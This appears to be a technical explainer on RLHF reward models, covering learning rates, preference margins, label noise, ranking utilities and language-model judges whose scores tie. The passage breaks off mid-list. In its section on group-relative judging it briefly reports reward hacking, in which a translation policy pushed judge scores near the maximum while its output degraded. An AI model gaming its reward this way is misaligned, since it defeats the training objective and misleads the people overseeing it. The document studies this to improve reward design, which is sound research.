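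Comparing learning rates alone can be misleading, because the number of updates matters as much. The reward model in the work on synthetic critiques received 155 updates at a peak learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, while the one in the reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work received about 1,450 at $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The learning rates differ 27-fold, but the products of rate and updates, which limit how far Adam can move each weight, are 0.012 and 0.004, about a threefold difference. A learning rate copied from a long run into a short one may therefore leave the reward model's weights almost unchanged.

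The learning rate rarely needs precise tuning. OpenAI found that changing it by up to 50% gave similar performance, so trying rates a factor of about three apart is a reasonable start.

The number of epochs needs more care. Lambert says that training for one epoch is the most common practice, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that several epochs quickly overfitted the reward model and clearly worsened its validation loss. *A Long Way to Go* trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs, and found no significant drop in accuracy even after five. The two papers used different data, but their findings are compatible, because loss can rise while accuracy stays the same if the model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

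When scores are close, stopping by accuracy can end training too early, because accuracy can level off before the margins reach the size that the labels support. Stopping by held-out loss avoids this, because the loss keeps falling as long as larger margins improve the predicted probabilities.

The policy and the reward model have separate learning rates. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) used $10^{-5}$ for the reward model, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and $9 \times 10^{-6}$ for PPO's value function. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* used $10^{-6}$ for the policy, a tenth of its reward model's rate, but *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for both. Raising the policy's learning rate changes how far the policy moves in response to the scores it receives, but does not change the reward model's score for any given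 output.

### A small sweep

The right learning rate can fix a reward model that training has barely changed or has damaged. A few short runs are enough to test whether the learning rate is the problem.

1. Choose 20,000 training pairs and set aside 1,000 more as held-out pairs, with no prompts in common. Also collect eight outputs from the current policy for each of 200 prompts.
2. Train from the same starting weights at peak rates of $10^{-6}$, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. Use one epoch, a batch of 32, a short warmup and a cosine schedule that falls to 10% of the peak. This gives 625 updates per run.
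3. Every 50 updates, record the held-out loss, accuracy and median absolute margin, the relative distance between hidden states, and the average standard deviation of scores within each policy prompt.
4. Abandon a run if the held-out loss is still within 0.002 of 0.693 after a third of the updates, or if it rises at three checks in a row.
5. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss from each run. Try a second epoch only if the loss was still falling at the end of the first.
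6. If the best rate is the lowest or highest of the five, add another beyond it. Then repeat the best two rates with a different random seed.

*A Long Way to Go* needed around two GPU hours for 10,000 examples. At that speed, the five runs and two repeats would take about 28 GPU hours, or less if some runs stop early. Lambert provides a small training script with an adjustable learning rate for practising first. He advises watching whether the margin between preferred and rejected answers grows.

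The held-out set should be fairly large. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* compared three learning rates for LLaMA2-7B-Base on 195 validation pairs. At 70% accuracy, the standard error with that many pairs is 3.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a broken run but too large to separate two good ones. With 1,000 pairs, it falls to 1.4 points.

The results below are invented. For simplicity, all the held-out margins in a run have the same size.

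| Peak learning rate | Held-out loss | Accuracy | Held-out margin | Standard deviation within policy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.678 | 66% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.624 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.602 | 71% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.829 | 70% | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.693 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The lowest learning rate is too low for a run of this length. At that rate, the model orders two thirds of the pairs correctly, but its margins are tiny. The highest rate has destroyed the backbone's ability to tell texts apart. Held-out loss is lowest at $10^{-5}$.

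At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the scores of the policy's outputs are almost three times as far apart as at $10^{-5}$. But the held-out margins have grown by the same factor, and the loss is worse than for tied scores. A developer who looked only at the last column would therefore choose the worse model. Multiplying the scores from the $10^{-5}$ run by 2.8 would spread them just as widely without making the model worse.

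In all four working runs, the standard deviation of scores within policy prompts is a tenth of the held-out margin. Changing the learning rate rescaled the scores but didn't change how well the reward model separates the policy's outputs relative to the held-out pairs. If people can see clear differences among those outputs, the next step is to add comparisons between answers like the policy's to the training data.

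## How preference data and the ranking loss set the spread of scores

Even a reward model with enough capacity and a good learning rate can give two answers nearly the same score when annotators are closely divided. If 55 of 100 annotators prefer one answer and 45 prefer the other, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the scores are nearly equal. This holds as long as the model learns general preferences. If it memorises individual rankings instead, the gaps between scores depend on the shape of the loss, regardless of how strongly annotators preferred one answer.

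### The margin that the labels call for

If annotators prefer one output to another with probability $p$, the average loss for the pair at margin $m$, and its slope, are

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -p\ln\sigma(m) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}'(m) = \sigma(m) - p$$

The slope is zero when $\sigma(m) = p$, so the best margin is

$$m^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Reward variance is half the mean squared difference between two outputs' scores, so if the root mean square difference is $m^*$, the reward standard deviation is $m^*/\sqrt{2}$.

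| Share preferring the better output | Best margin | Loss at that margin | Reward standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.688 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.29 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.583 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.325 | 1.55 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.056 | 3.25 |

A small margin is correct for the 55% pair, and extra capacity shouldn't change that. A larger model that gave this pair a margin of 2 would have an average loss of 1.03 on it, higher than the 0.693 for a tie.

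The table uses $p$, but many datasets instead report how often two annotators agree. Two independent annotators agree with probability $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree on 73% of pairs and all pairs are equally hard, $p$ is about 84% and the best margin is 1.65. Mistaking the 73% for $p$ would give a margin of 1.0, which could make a healthy reward model look overconfident.

Careless labels shrink margins too. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed at random, the data show a preference of

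$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If a quarter of the labels are randomly reversed, a 90% preference appears as 70% in the data, and the best margin falls from 2.2 to 0.85. Even for a unanimous preference, the best margin is only $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$. Label smoothing, a common setting that treats each label as slightly uncertain, limits the margin in the same way. Random reversals keep the order of the scores, but multiplying the rewards restores only part of the lost spread, because strong preferences shrink by a larger factor than weak ones.

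Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with a single label, so they don't directly record the 55% preference rate. The reward model recovers it by averaging over many similar pairs. Some labels favour one kind of answer and some the other, and the margin settles where their gradients cancel. This fails if the model memorises individual pairs, because it then fits each label separately, so $p$ is effectively 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

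Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, analysed the error that a single label introduces. For a pair whose label matches the majority, the loss from one label and the loss from the full set of votes differ by $(1-p)\,m$. They average the square of this difference over the dataset and write it as

$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

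From this they conclude that pairs with strong, uniform preferences give the most accurate loss. But they split the average into two factors, which requires $p$ and $m$ to be unrelated, and they estimate $p$ as $\sigma(m)$, which depends on $m$. Without the split, the squared error is $\sigma(-m)^2 m^2$, which is zero for a tied pair and largest near a margin of 1.3.

Their conclusion is better supported for the gradient, which trains the model. A single label pushes the margin upwards more strongly than the full set of votes would, by exactly $1-p$. This excess is 0.45 for a 55% pair and 0.10 for a 90% pair, so close pairs do have the least reliable labels.

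Asking more people is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating $p$ to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes up to 97 annotations per pair. Even that is imprecise for a close pair. An estimate of 55%, for example, gives a range of 45% to 65%, which corresponds to margins from −0.20 to 0.62.

### Cleaning labels and selecting pairs

One way to find doubtful labels is to look at how reward models score the training pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data and averaged the ten margins for each pair. A negative average means the models tend to disagree with the label they trained on.

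Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. Training on the fifth of pairs with the lowest averages made validation accuracy worse, and training on the next fifth left it at about 50%. The remaining pairs improved it, although the top tenth alone did not give the best result. They proposed reversing the labels of the most suspect pairs and replacing hard labels on ambiguous pairs with soft probabilities. Reversing a wrong label can widen a margin that the error had cancelled, while softening an ambiguous label keeps its margin appropriately small.

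Lin and colleagues tested a simpler method, which discards the doubtful pairs. They train one reward model on all the data and compute the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, which they call the preference difference. They then train a second reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. To check that the gap reflects how clear a preference is, they had GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs twelve times. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 was unanimous on more than half and agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. Among the 20% with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40%.

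The main experiment trained three language models with PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer to the dataset's preferred answer. For each method, it gives the best result across the proportions of data tried.

| Starting model | SFT only | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% kept) |
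| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |

Training on selected pairs beat training on all the data by 5 to 11 points. With 512 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly one to two points, not counting variation between training runs. For Mistral, a random 60% of the pairs beat the full dataset by 4.5 points. Discarding data at random has no obvious reason to help, so differences of that size may partly be luck, or come from choosing the best of several proportions. The gain from selection is more convincing because it appears in all three models.

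The selected data also changed the reward model's margins. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed about the same, but the average of $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice, rose. Lin and colleagues call this average calibrated accuracy, but a higher value need not mean better calibration. If a reward model is right on 70% of pairs, raising the size of every margin from 0.85 to 3 increases the average from 0.58 to 0.68 but also increases the loss.

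The policies may have improved because the second reward model learned better preferences from cleaner labels, or because its larger scores outweighed the KL penalty. One way to separate the two explanations would be to multiply the first model's scores by a constant so that both models have the same within-prompt standard deviation, then train a policy on each.

The sign of the gap also matters when copying this method. Lin and colleagues define the gap as an absolute difference, so a pair with a reversed label can pass the filter if the first model scores the rejected response much higher. Filtering on the signed gap, preferred score minus rejected score, removes such pairs as well as close ones. However, Lin and colleagues report that starting from the smallest gaps produced reward models with accuracy below 50%. This is more typical of reversed labels than of ambiguous ones, and suggests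 that their ranking may have used the sign.

When the aim is to repair flat scores, filtering out close pairs may remove the comparisons most like those the reward model will face in RLHF, because two samples from the same policy are often close in quality. Lin and colleagues found that performance generally fell when they kept less than about half of the data, and they suspect a related problem, that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference. It makes more sense to keep comparisons between the current policy's outputs and collect extra votes on them than to discard them because the present reward model can't separate them.

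### Losses that ask for a wider gap

Instead of changing the data, developers can change the loss so that it asks for a larger margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma(m - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is a margin set separately for each pair. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) based it on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. Wang and colleagues set it to the average gap between the two answers' scores across their ten reward models.

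Adding a margin $\mu$ to the ranking loss widens the best score gap $m$ between two answers only when annotators favour one of them. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and annotators prefer one answer with probability $p$. Adding the margin raises the best gap from 0.20 to 0.37 at $p = 0.55$, and from 2.2 to 3.1 at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.5$ the best gap is still zero, because the loss pushes the scores apart equally often in both directions. With the margin, $\sigma(m)$ no longer estimates the share of people who prefer an answer.

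In the Llama 2 experiments, the extra margin raised average accuracy by about half a percentage point. It also split the scores more sharply into high and low groups, and Touvron and colleagues noted that PPO and similar algorithms may be sensitive to such a change. When scores split this way, their overall variance can increase while the scores of good answers move closer together.

Wang and colleagues also added a contrastive loss, which trains the hidden states directly. The model processes each text twice with different units switched off at random, and the loss pulls the two resulting hidden states together while pushing them away from those of other texts. This helps where the Bradley–Terry loss is weak, since its gradient on the scalar head is small when the hidden states of the two answers are close. They report that their reward models became better at telling preferred answers from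 rejected ones. However, the contrastive loss doesn't rank answers and may also separate two equally good ones, so training still needs the ranking loss to identify which direction corresponds to quality.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that a reward model can also learn to widen the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses without taking the prompt into account, and that it may then generalise poorly to prompts and responses unlike its training data. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt, and use the first part to decide which training examples to prioritise.

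A reward model that has learned to favour length and formatting can produce large score margins on held-out pairs, but those margins disappear if the policy's answers are similar in length and formatting. Training this model with a loss that requires larger margins increases its margins on the dataset without helping it separate the policy's outputs.

### Why centring does not separate scores

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the level of the scores, so some developers add a centring term that keeps them near zero:

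$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}} = c\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs and $c$ is a small coefficient. Let $s$ be the average of the two scores. Then $r^+ = s + m/2$ and $r^- = s - m/2$, and the term becomes $4cs^2$. It doesn't contain $m$. Its gradient moves both scores up or down by the same amount and leaves the gap between them alone. Scores of 7.02 and 6.98 move towards 0.02 and −0.02.

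A penalty on the squares of the individual scores looks similar but behaves differently:

$$c\,\big[(r^+)^2 + (r^-)^2\big] = 2cs^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}cm^2$$

This version does contain the margin, and it makes the margin smaller. With $c = 0.1$, the best margin for a 90% preference falls from 2.2 to 1.24, so a developer who adds this version to fix flat scores will make them flatter.

Centring can affect the spread indirectly if a later step bends the scale. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) chooses a reference response for each prompt, subtracts that response's score and trains the policy on

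$$u(x,y) = \ln\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The aim is a policy whose outputs are "good" in a yes-or-no sense, so the transformed reward is the log-probability that an output is good. This reward changes little among outputs that score well above the reference. Outputs 4 and 5 points above it receive −0.018 and −0.007, a gap of about 0.01, while outputs 4 and 5 points below it differ by 0.99. The choice of reference therefore determines which outputs the policy can learn to tell apart. If the reference is too weak, the transformation can flatten nearly all of the policy's scores, even though the raw reward model separates them well. This may be intended, since it reduces the incentive to keep raising scores on outputs that are good enough. Comparing the scores before and after the transformation shows whether it is the cause of a small reward variance.

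### What happens when the model can fit every ranking

Song and colleagues studied the opposite extreme from a reward model that has learned too little. Their data contain several outputs for each prompt, ranked from best to worst. Training maximises the sum

$$\sum_{i<j} U(r_i - r_j)$$

over all pairs for each prompt, where $r_1$ is the score of the best output, $r_n$ that of the worst, and $U$ is an increasing utility function. Choosing $U(z) = \ln\sigma(z)$ gives the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. The scores lie between 0 and 1.

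Their main assumption is that the reward model is large enough, and trains for long enough, to give every output in the data whatever score the objective favours. The prompts then no longer compete for the same weights, and training in effect solves a separate problem for each one:

$$\max_{1 \ge r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_n \ge 0}\; \sum_{i<j} U(r_i - r_j)$$

The scores in this problem depend only on $U$ and the number of outputs. The problem doesn't include the prompt or the text of the outputs, and a ranking records which output is better but not by how much. Every prompt with four ranked outputs therefore gets the same four scores, so the reward distribution is prompt-independent.

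Four outputs are enough to show how the choice of utility matters. With the linear utility $U(z) = z$, the sum is

$$3r_1 + r_2 - r_3 - 3r_4$$

It is largest when the first two scores are as high as possible and the last two are as low as possible, which gives 1, 1, 0, 0.

For a logarithmic utility, the best and worst outputs again score 1 and 0. By symmetry, the middle two score $1-t$ and $t$. The sum is then $2\ln t + 2\ln(1-t) + \ln(1-2t)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

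$$\frac{1}{t} = \frac{1}{1-t} + \frac{1}{1-2t} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 5t^2 - 5t + 1 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \approx 0.28$$

The scores are 1, 0.72, 0.28 and 0. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as two scores approach each other, so this utility never allows a tie.

| Utility | Four scores | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| $\ln\sigma(z)$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| $\ln z$ | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | 0.15 |
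| $-1/z$ | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | 0.14 |

The Bradley–Terry utility gives the same result as the linear one here because it is nearly linear over such a short range. The first two scores separate only if the range is wider than $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. On a scale from 0 to 4, for instance, the best scores are about 4, 2.79, 1.21 and 0. Most reward models have no fixed range. Without one, a model that fits every ranking has no best set of scores, because widening all the gaps always lowers the loss. If each output's score could be adjusted independently, gradient descent would push the scores towards equal spacing as they spread apart without limit, and the pattern would still be the same for every prompt.

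As the number of outputs per prompt grows, the scores for several utilities approach a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The density at score $r$ is

$$f(r) \propto r^{a-1}(1-r)^{a-1}, \qquad
a = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)/2 & \text{for } U(z) = z^{\gamma},\; 0<\gamma<1 \\ 1/2 & \text{for } U(z) = \ln z \\ (1+\gamma)/2 & \text{for } U(z) = -z^{-\gamma},\; 0<\gamma<1 \end{cases}$$

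When $a$ is below 1, scores pile up at both ends of the scale, and the smaller $a$ is, the fewer fall in between. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the utility in the top line becomes linear, and half the outputs score 1 while the other half score 0. In the bottom line, the same limit gives evenly spread scores.

The variance of this distribution is $1/(8a+4)$, so its standard deviation ranges from 0.29 for evenly spread scores to 0.5 for the two-way split, which is large on a scale one unit wide. None of these utilities gives near-identical scores to all of a prompt's ranked outputs, even if people think they are equally good.

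### The length experiment and the prompt-aware remedy

Song and colleagues tested the theory with a reward they could measure exactly, the number of words in an answer. They took questions with long answers and cut each answer to eight different lengths. The lengths were spread almost evenly for questions they treated as open-ended, and clustered around a short and a long value for those they treated as concrete. They added a sentence to each question to indicate its type, then trained DeBERTa, a relatively small language model, on 8,192 such questions.

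With a single utility for all questions, the scores for open-ended and concrete questions became more alike during training. The linear utility produced high and low clusters even for open-ended questions, and $-1/z$ produced evenly spread scores even for concrete ones. The pattern also appeared on test questions, so it wasn't limited to outputs whose rankings the model had memorised.

The proposed remedy, prompt-aware training, chooses the utility according to the prompt. In the experiment, concrete questions used the linear utility and open-ended ones used $-1/z$. The two types then kept different score distributions.

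But prompt-aware training requires knowing the right score distribution for each prompt beforehand. In the experiment, the added sentence supplied this, whereas a real prompt may be partly factual and partly a matter of taste. The experiment also had only 16 test questions, used answer length, which is much easier to learn than human preference, and measured the reward model's scores without training a policy on them. It shows that the utility can control the shape of the distribution, but not that prompt-aware training improves RLHF.

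The method also needs several ranked outputs per prompt. With only one pair, the optimal scores on a 0-to-1 scale are 1 and 0 for any increasing utility, so choosing a different utility doesn't change them.

Recording how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another addresses the cause more directly. Suppose annotators compare four answers to "What is the capital of New Zealand?", two of them correct. They split evenly between the two correct answers and between the two wrong ones, but prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 99% of the time. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with these proportions as soft labels, puts the two groups 4.6 points apart and ties the scores within each group. For "Write a short story about your best friend", annotators might prefer each of four stories to the next best by 60% to 40%. The loss is then lowest when neighbouring stories are 0.41 points apart, which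 separates the best from the worst by 1.22. Both prompts use the same loss but get different score distributions, even if the reward model has unlimited capacity, because the labels now reflect the strength of each preference. This approach requires repeated annotation, which Lin and colleagues considered impractical for a whole dataset, though a developer might manage it for a few hundred prompts.

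Early stopping is the simpler alternative. It ends training before the model can fit each ranking separately, while what the model learns from one prompt still affects its scores on others and its margins partly reflect how consistent the labels are. Choosing when to stop is difficult because score gaps on easy prompts may already be exaggerated while scores on hard prompts are still nearly tied. Reward models are usually trained for a single epoch, which already limits reward collapse because each ranking contributes only once.

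### Opposite conditions, opposite repairs

A flat reward model and a prompt-independent one can both lead to disappointing RLHF, but they arise under nearly opposite conditions.

| | Flat scores from underfitting | Prompt-independent reward distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and training | Too little of one or both | Ample capacity and long training |
| Training loss | Near 0.693 | Close to the lowest possible value |
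| Scores for one prompt's ranked outputs | Close together | Far apart, in the same pattern on every prompt |
| Effect on the policy | Updates are weak | Updates are strong, but their size doesn't match the difference in quality |
| Further training on the same data | May help | Makes it worse |

If a reward model produces the same spread of scores for every prompt, the policy may learn to prefer one of two equally good replies as strongly as it learns to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. A larger reward model or more epochs would make this error worse.

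To detect the prompt-independent pattern, a developer can take prompts with the same number of ranked outputs, subtract each prompt's mean score and plot the sorted scores on one chart. If the curves are the same for prompts on which annotators nearly agree and prompts on which they are almost evenly split, the gaps between the reward model's scores don't reflect the strength of people's preferences. The plot should include outputs from the reward model's training data as well as held-out ones, because memorisation is clearest in the training data.

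A wide spread of scores on those ranked outputs doesn't rule out reward collapse later in RLHF. In the four-output example with the linear utility, the best and second-best outputs both score 1. If the policy improves until all its outputs resemble those two, the reward model will give them nearly equal scores, even though its scores on the training data have a variance of 0.25.

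## Language-model judges and rubrics that give tied scores

Most of the reward models discussed so far end in a scalar head. Many developers instead ask a language model to read each output and write down its reward. This judge may give a mark, say from 1 to 10, or check whether the output meets each criterion in a rubric, a list of what makes a good answer. A scalar head might score two similar answers 2.31 and 2.28, while a judge limited to whole marks might give both an 8. Rescaling can't separate the tied scores.

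### Why written marks tie

A judge scoring on a ten-point scale may use only a few of the ten scores. Suppose 60% of outputs get a 10, 25% get a 9 and 15% get an 8. Two outputs drawn at random then tie with probability $0.6^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.45$. If the judge used all ten scores equally often, the probability would be 0.10.

Real judges bunch their scores in a similar way. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had several language models score pairs of responses in which one was known to be preferred. On a 1–10 scale, the preferred responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. Choosing one response from each pair at random would pick the preferred one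 50% of the time, because this method doesn't allow ties.

How much the scores bunch together depends on the judge, and a larger judge isn't necessarily better. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on research-level mathematics, GPT-OSS judges with 20 and 120 billion parameters spread their scores over most of a 1–10 scale. Two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10, and the bunching was worse in the 235-billion-parameter model than in the 30-billion-parameter one. Plotting a judge's scores for a few hundred policy outputs before training shows whether the scores bunch.

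Comparing each output with a fixed reference output can also give tied scores. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, first scored each rubric criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and about half of the scores were close to the maximum. It then had the judge decide whether each report won, tied or lost against one from a stronger teacher model. The policy was still weak, so its reports nearly always lost and almost every score was 0.

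Tied scores are harder to notice when the judge's score is only one part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score for a model's reasoning with the result of executing its plan. If the judge gives every output in a group the same score, the outputs have the same order by expected reward as by execution success, and GRPO's normalisation removes any constant that the score added to the reward or multiplied it by. The total reward still varies, so you would need to log the judge's scores separately to see that they no longer affect training.

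### A five-item rubric before and after the policy improves

Suppose a rubric for the sky prompt gives one point each for saying that sunlight is a mix of colours, saying that air scatters blue light more than red, avoiding unexplained technical words, making a comparison with something familiar, and staying under 150 words. The policy writes eight answers at each of three stages of training. The answers' total scores are invented.

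| Stage | Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | Tied pairs out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 1.22 | 3 |
| Later | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.88 | 0.33 | 21 |
| Later still | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 0 | 28 |

A five-item rubric has only six possible totals, so some of the eight answers have to tie even at the early stage, but the policy still learns a lot from the differences in score. At the second stage, GRPO gives the answer with 4 points an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven complete answers +0.38. The policy learns to avoid one omission, but not which of the complete answers explains the sky best. At the third stage it learns nothing from this prompt, although a reader might still find some answers much clearer than others.

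Tied scores can become common abruptly as the policy improves. If an answer meets each of five criteria independently with probability $q$, all eight answers get full marks with probability $q^{40}$. This probability is 1.5% when $q$ is 0.90, 13% at 0.95 and 45% at 0.98. A rubric can therefore separate answers for most of a run and soon afterwards give tied scores on many prompts.

Longer rubrics help less than their length suggests, because many criteria receive the same verdict for every output in a group. Yazdani and colleagues found that the share of such criteria ranged from 52.3% to 80.5% across four datasets and three policies. At those rates, only two to five items in a ten-item rubric would typically separate any of the outputs.

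### Finer marks

One way to reduce ties is to replace yes-or-no verdicts with a longer scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with marks from 0 to 10 and kept the rest of the training setup fixed. The marks reduced ties between responses in all eight settings for which it reports reward statistics, and in seven of them reduced the number of groups in which every response got the same reward. Policies trained with the marks scored higher in 10 of 16 matched comparisons. They scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of the other eight. Fewer ties therefore did not always produce a better policy, and the benefit seems to depend on how good the judge is.

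Averaging repeated marks also gives a finer scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 marks per solution when it compared judging prompts. Doing this at every training step would take a lot of compute. Averaging breaks ties even between equally good outputs. If repeated marks for one output have a standard deviation of 0.5, two equally good outputs marked ten times each will typically have averages about 0.2 apart.

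### Scoring a whole group together

A judge that sees all the outputs for a prompt at once can compare them directly. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this for machine translation in *GRRM*, named after their Group Relative Reward Model. They first had two large language models score the same translations one at a time and in groups, and counted how often a translation got the maximum score. The ranges below cover seven test sets.

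| Judge | Maximum marks, scored one at a time | Maximum marks, scored together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

One example is a Chinese sign that literally offers a "seven-five discount" on all dishes, meaning customers pay 75% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 gave the translations "75% off" and "25% off" a score of 10 each when it scored them separately, because both are fluent and plausible. When it scored them together, it gave "75% off" a 1 and "25% off" a 10.

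Running such large judges during training would be too slow, so Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do the same job.

1. A translation model writes two to four translations of each of about 18,800 Chinese or English texts. Half the time, the reference translation joins the group.
2. Gemini-2.5-Pro compares the translations in each group, ranks them and marks them.
3. Qwen2.5-7B learns by supervised finetuning to write a comparison, a ranking and whole-number marks from 0 to 10.
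4. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for the share of pairs it orders as Gemini did, plus a bonus for gaps of the right size. It earns nothing if its marks contradict its own ranking.
5. During GRPO training of the translation policy, the finished model marks four translations of each text in a single pass.

The policy did improve. The table shows the scores that another language model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to translations of standard test sets. The single-output model and the Bradley–Terry model also started from Qwen2.5-7B and learned from Gemini's judgments.

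| Reward model used in GRPO | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT policy) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Writes marks for one output at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley–Terry, scalar head | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The single-output model's scores quickly rose close to the maximum, while the policy's translations became far worse and it tended to answer in English when asked for another language. This is reward hacking as well as saturation. Yang and colleagues report the same hacking with the Bradley–Terry model, whose scores rarely tie, so GRRM's advantage can't come only from breaking ties.

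How GRRM compares with the Bradley–Terry model also depends on the policy. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy that translates without reasoning first, the Bradley–Terry model came within one point of GRRM in all three columns. GRRM still led by 2.5 points on difficult Chinese-to-English texts full of idioms and slang.

GRRM takes less compute than writing a separate evaluation for each output, but more than a scalar head, which generates no text. It may also rank less accurately in groups much larger than the groups of four it was trained on.

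### When the outputs are equally good

A judge asked to rank four equally good translations can usually find some difference between them. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, three translations of a sentence about Afghan democracy refer to women's "political status", "political role" and "political clout". All three got 10 when scored separately, but 10, 9 and 8 when scored together. Dividing by the standard deviation would give these scores the same advantages as 10, 5 and 0.

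Yang and colleagues see the finer distinctions as a strength, because the judge can focus on style when no translation contains a serious error. GRRM can also give ties, as in A > B = C, and in training it is rewarded for a pair that Gemini tied only if it ties the pair too. The settings for policy training are largely the same as those for GRRM's own reinforcement learning, which left out division by the standard deviation. If the policy runs left it out too, a one-mark gap would have had a tenth of the influence of a ten-mark gap.

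There is good evidence that scoring outputs together adds information when they differ. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored pairs of translations, one by a human expert and one by a weak model. When it scored the two translations separately, it gave the expert's the higher score in 51.3% of pairs. Even if all the other pairs had been ties, breaking them at random would have raised its accuracy to only 75.6%. Scoring the two together raised it to 88.9%.

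But these tests provide little evidence about outputs of equal quality. Yang and colleagues assumed that the expert's translation was always better. In their sets with human ratings, randomly chosen translations often had similar ratings near the top of the scale, so they made sure each group included the highest- and lowest-rated translations. Outputs from a well-trained policy may be more like the randomly chosen translations.

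They also acknowledge the reverse problem, that the best translation in a group may still get a high mark when all of them are poor. They suggest combining relative marks with an absolute standard, but leave this for future work.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a different form of relative scoring in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. A learned preference model compares each output with the others in its group along three dimensions, which might correspond to qualities such as helpfulness or factual accuracy. The algorithm averages each output's comparisons, normalises the averages within each dimension and sums them with weights that depend on the prompt. If all the outputs score the same on a dimension, their advantages on that dimension are zero. This rule handles exact ties, but not tiny differences between equally good outputs.

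The policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter preference model had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. The method also monitors training for reward hacking and adjusts the weights and KL penalty in response, so the gain can't be attributed to relative scoring alone.

### Rewriting the rubric as the policy improves

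Another approach still scores outputs one at a time but replaces criteria that the policy already meets. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, which trains one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics for them. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter judge stays fixed.

1. For each of 64 prompts, the model writes a rubric and eight answers, and the judge scores the answers.
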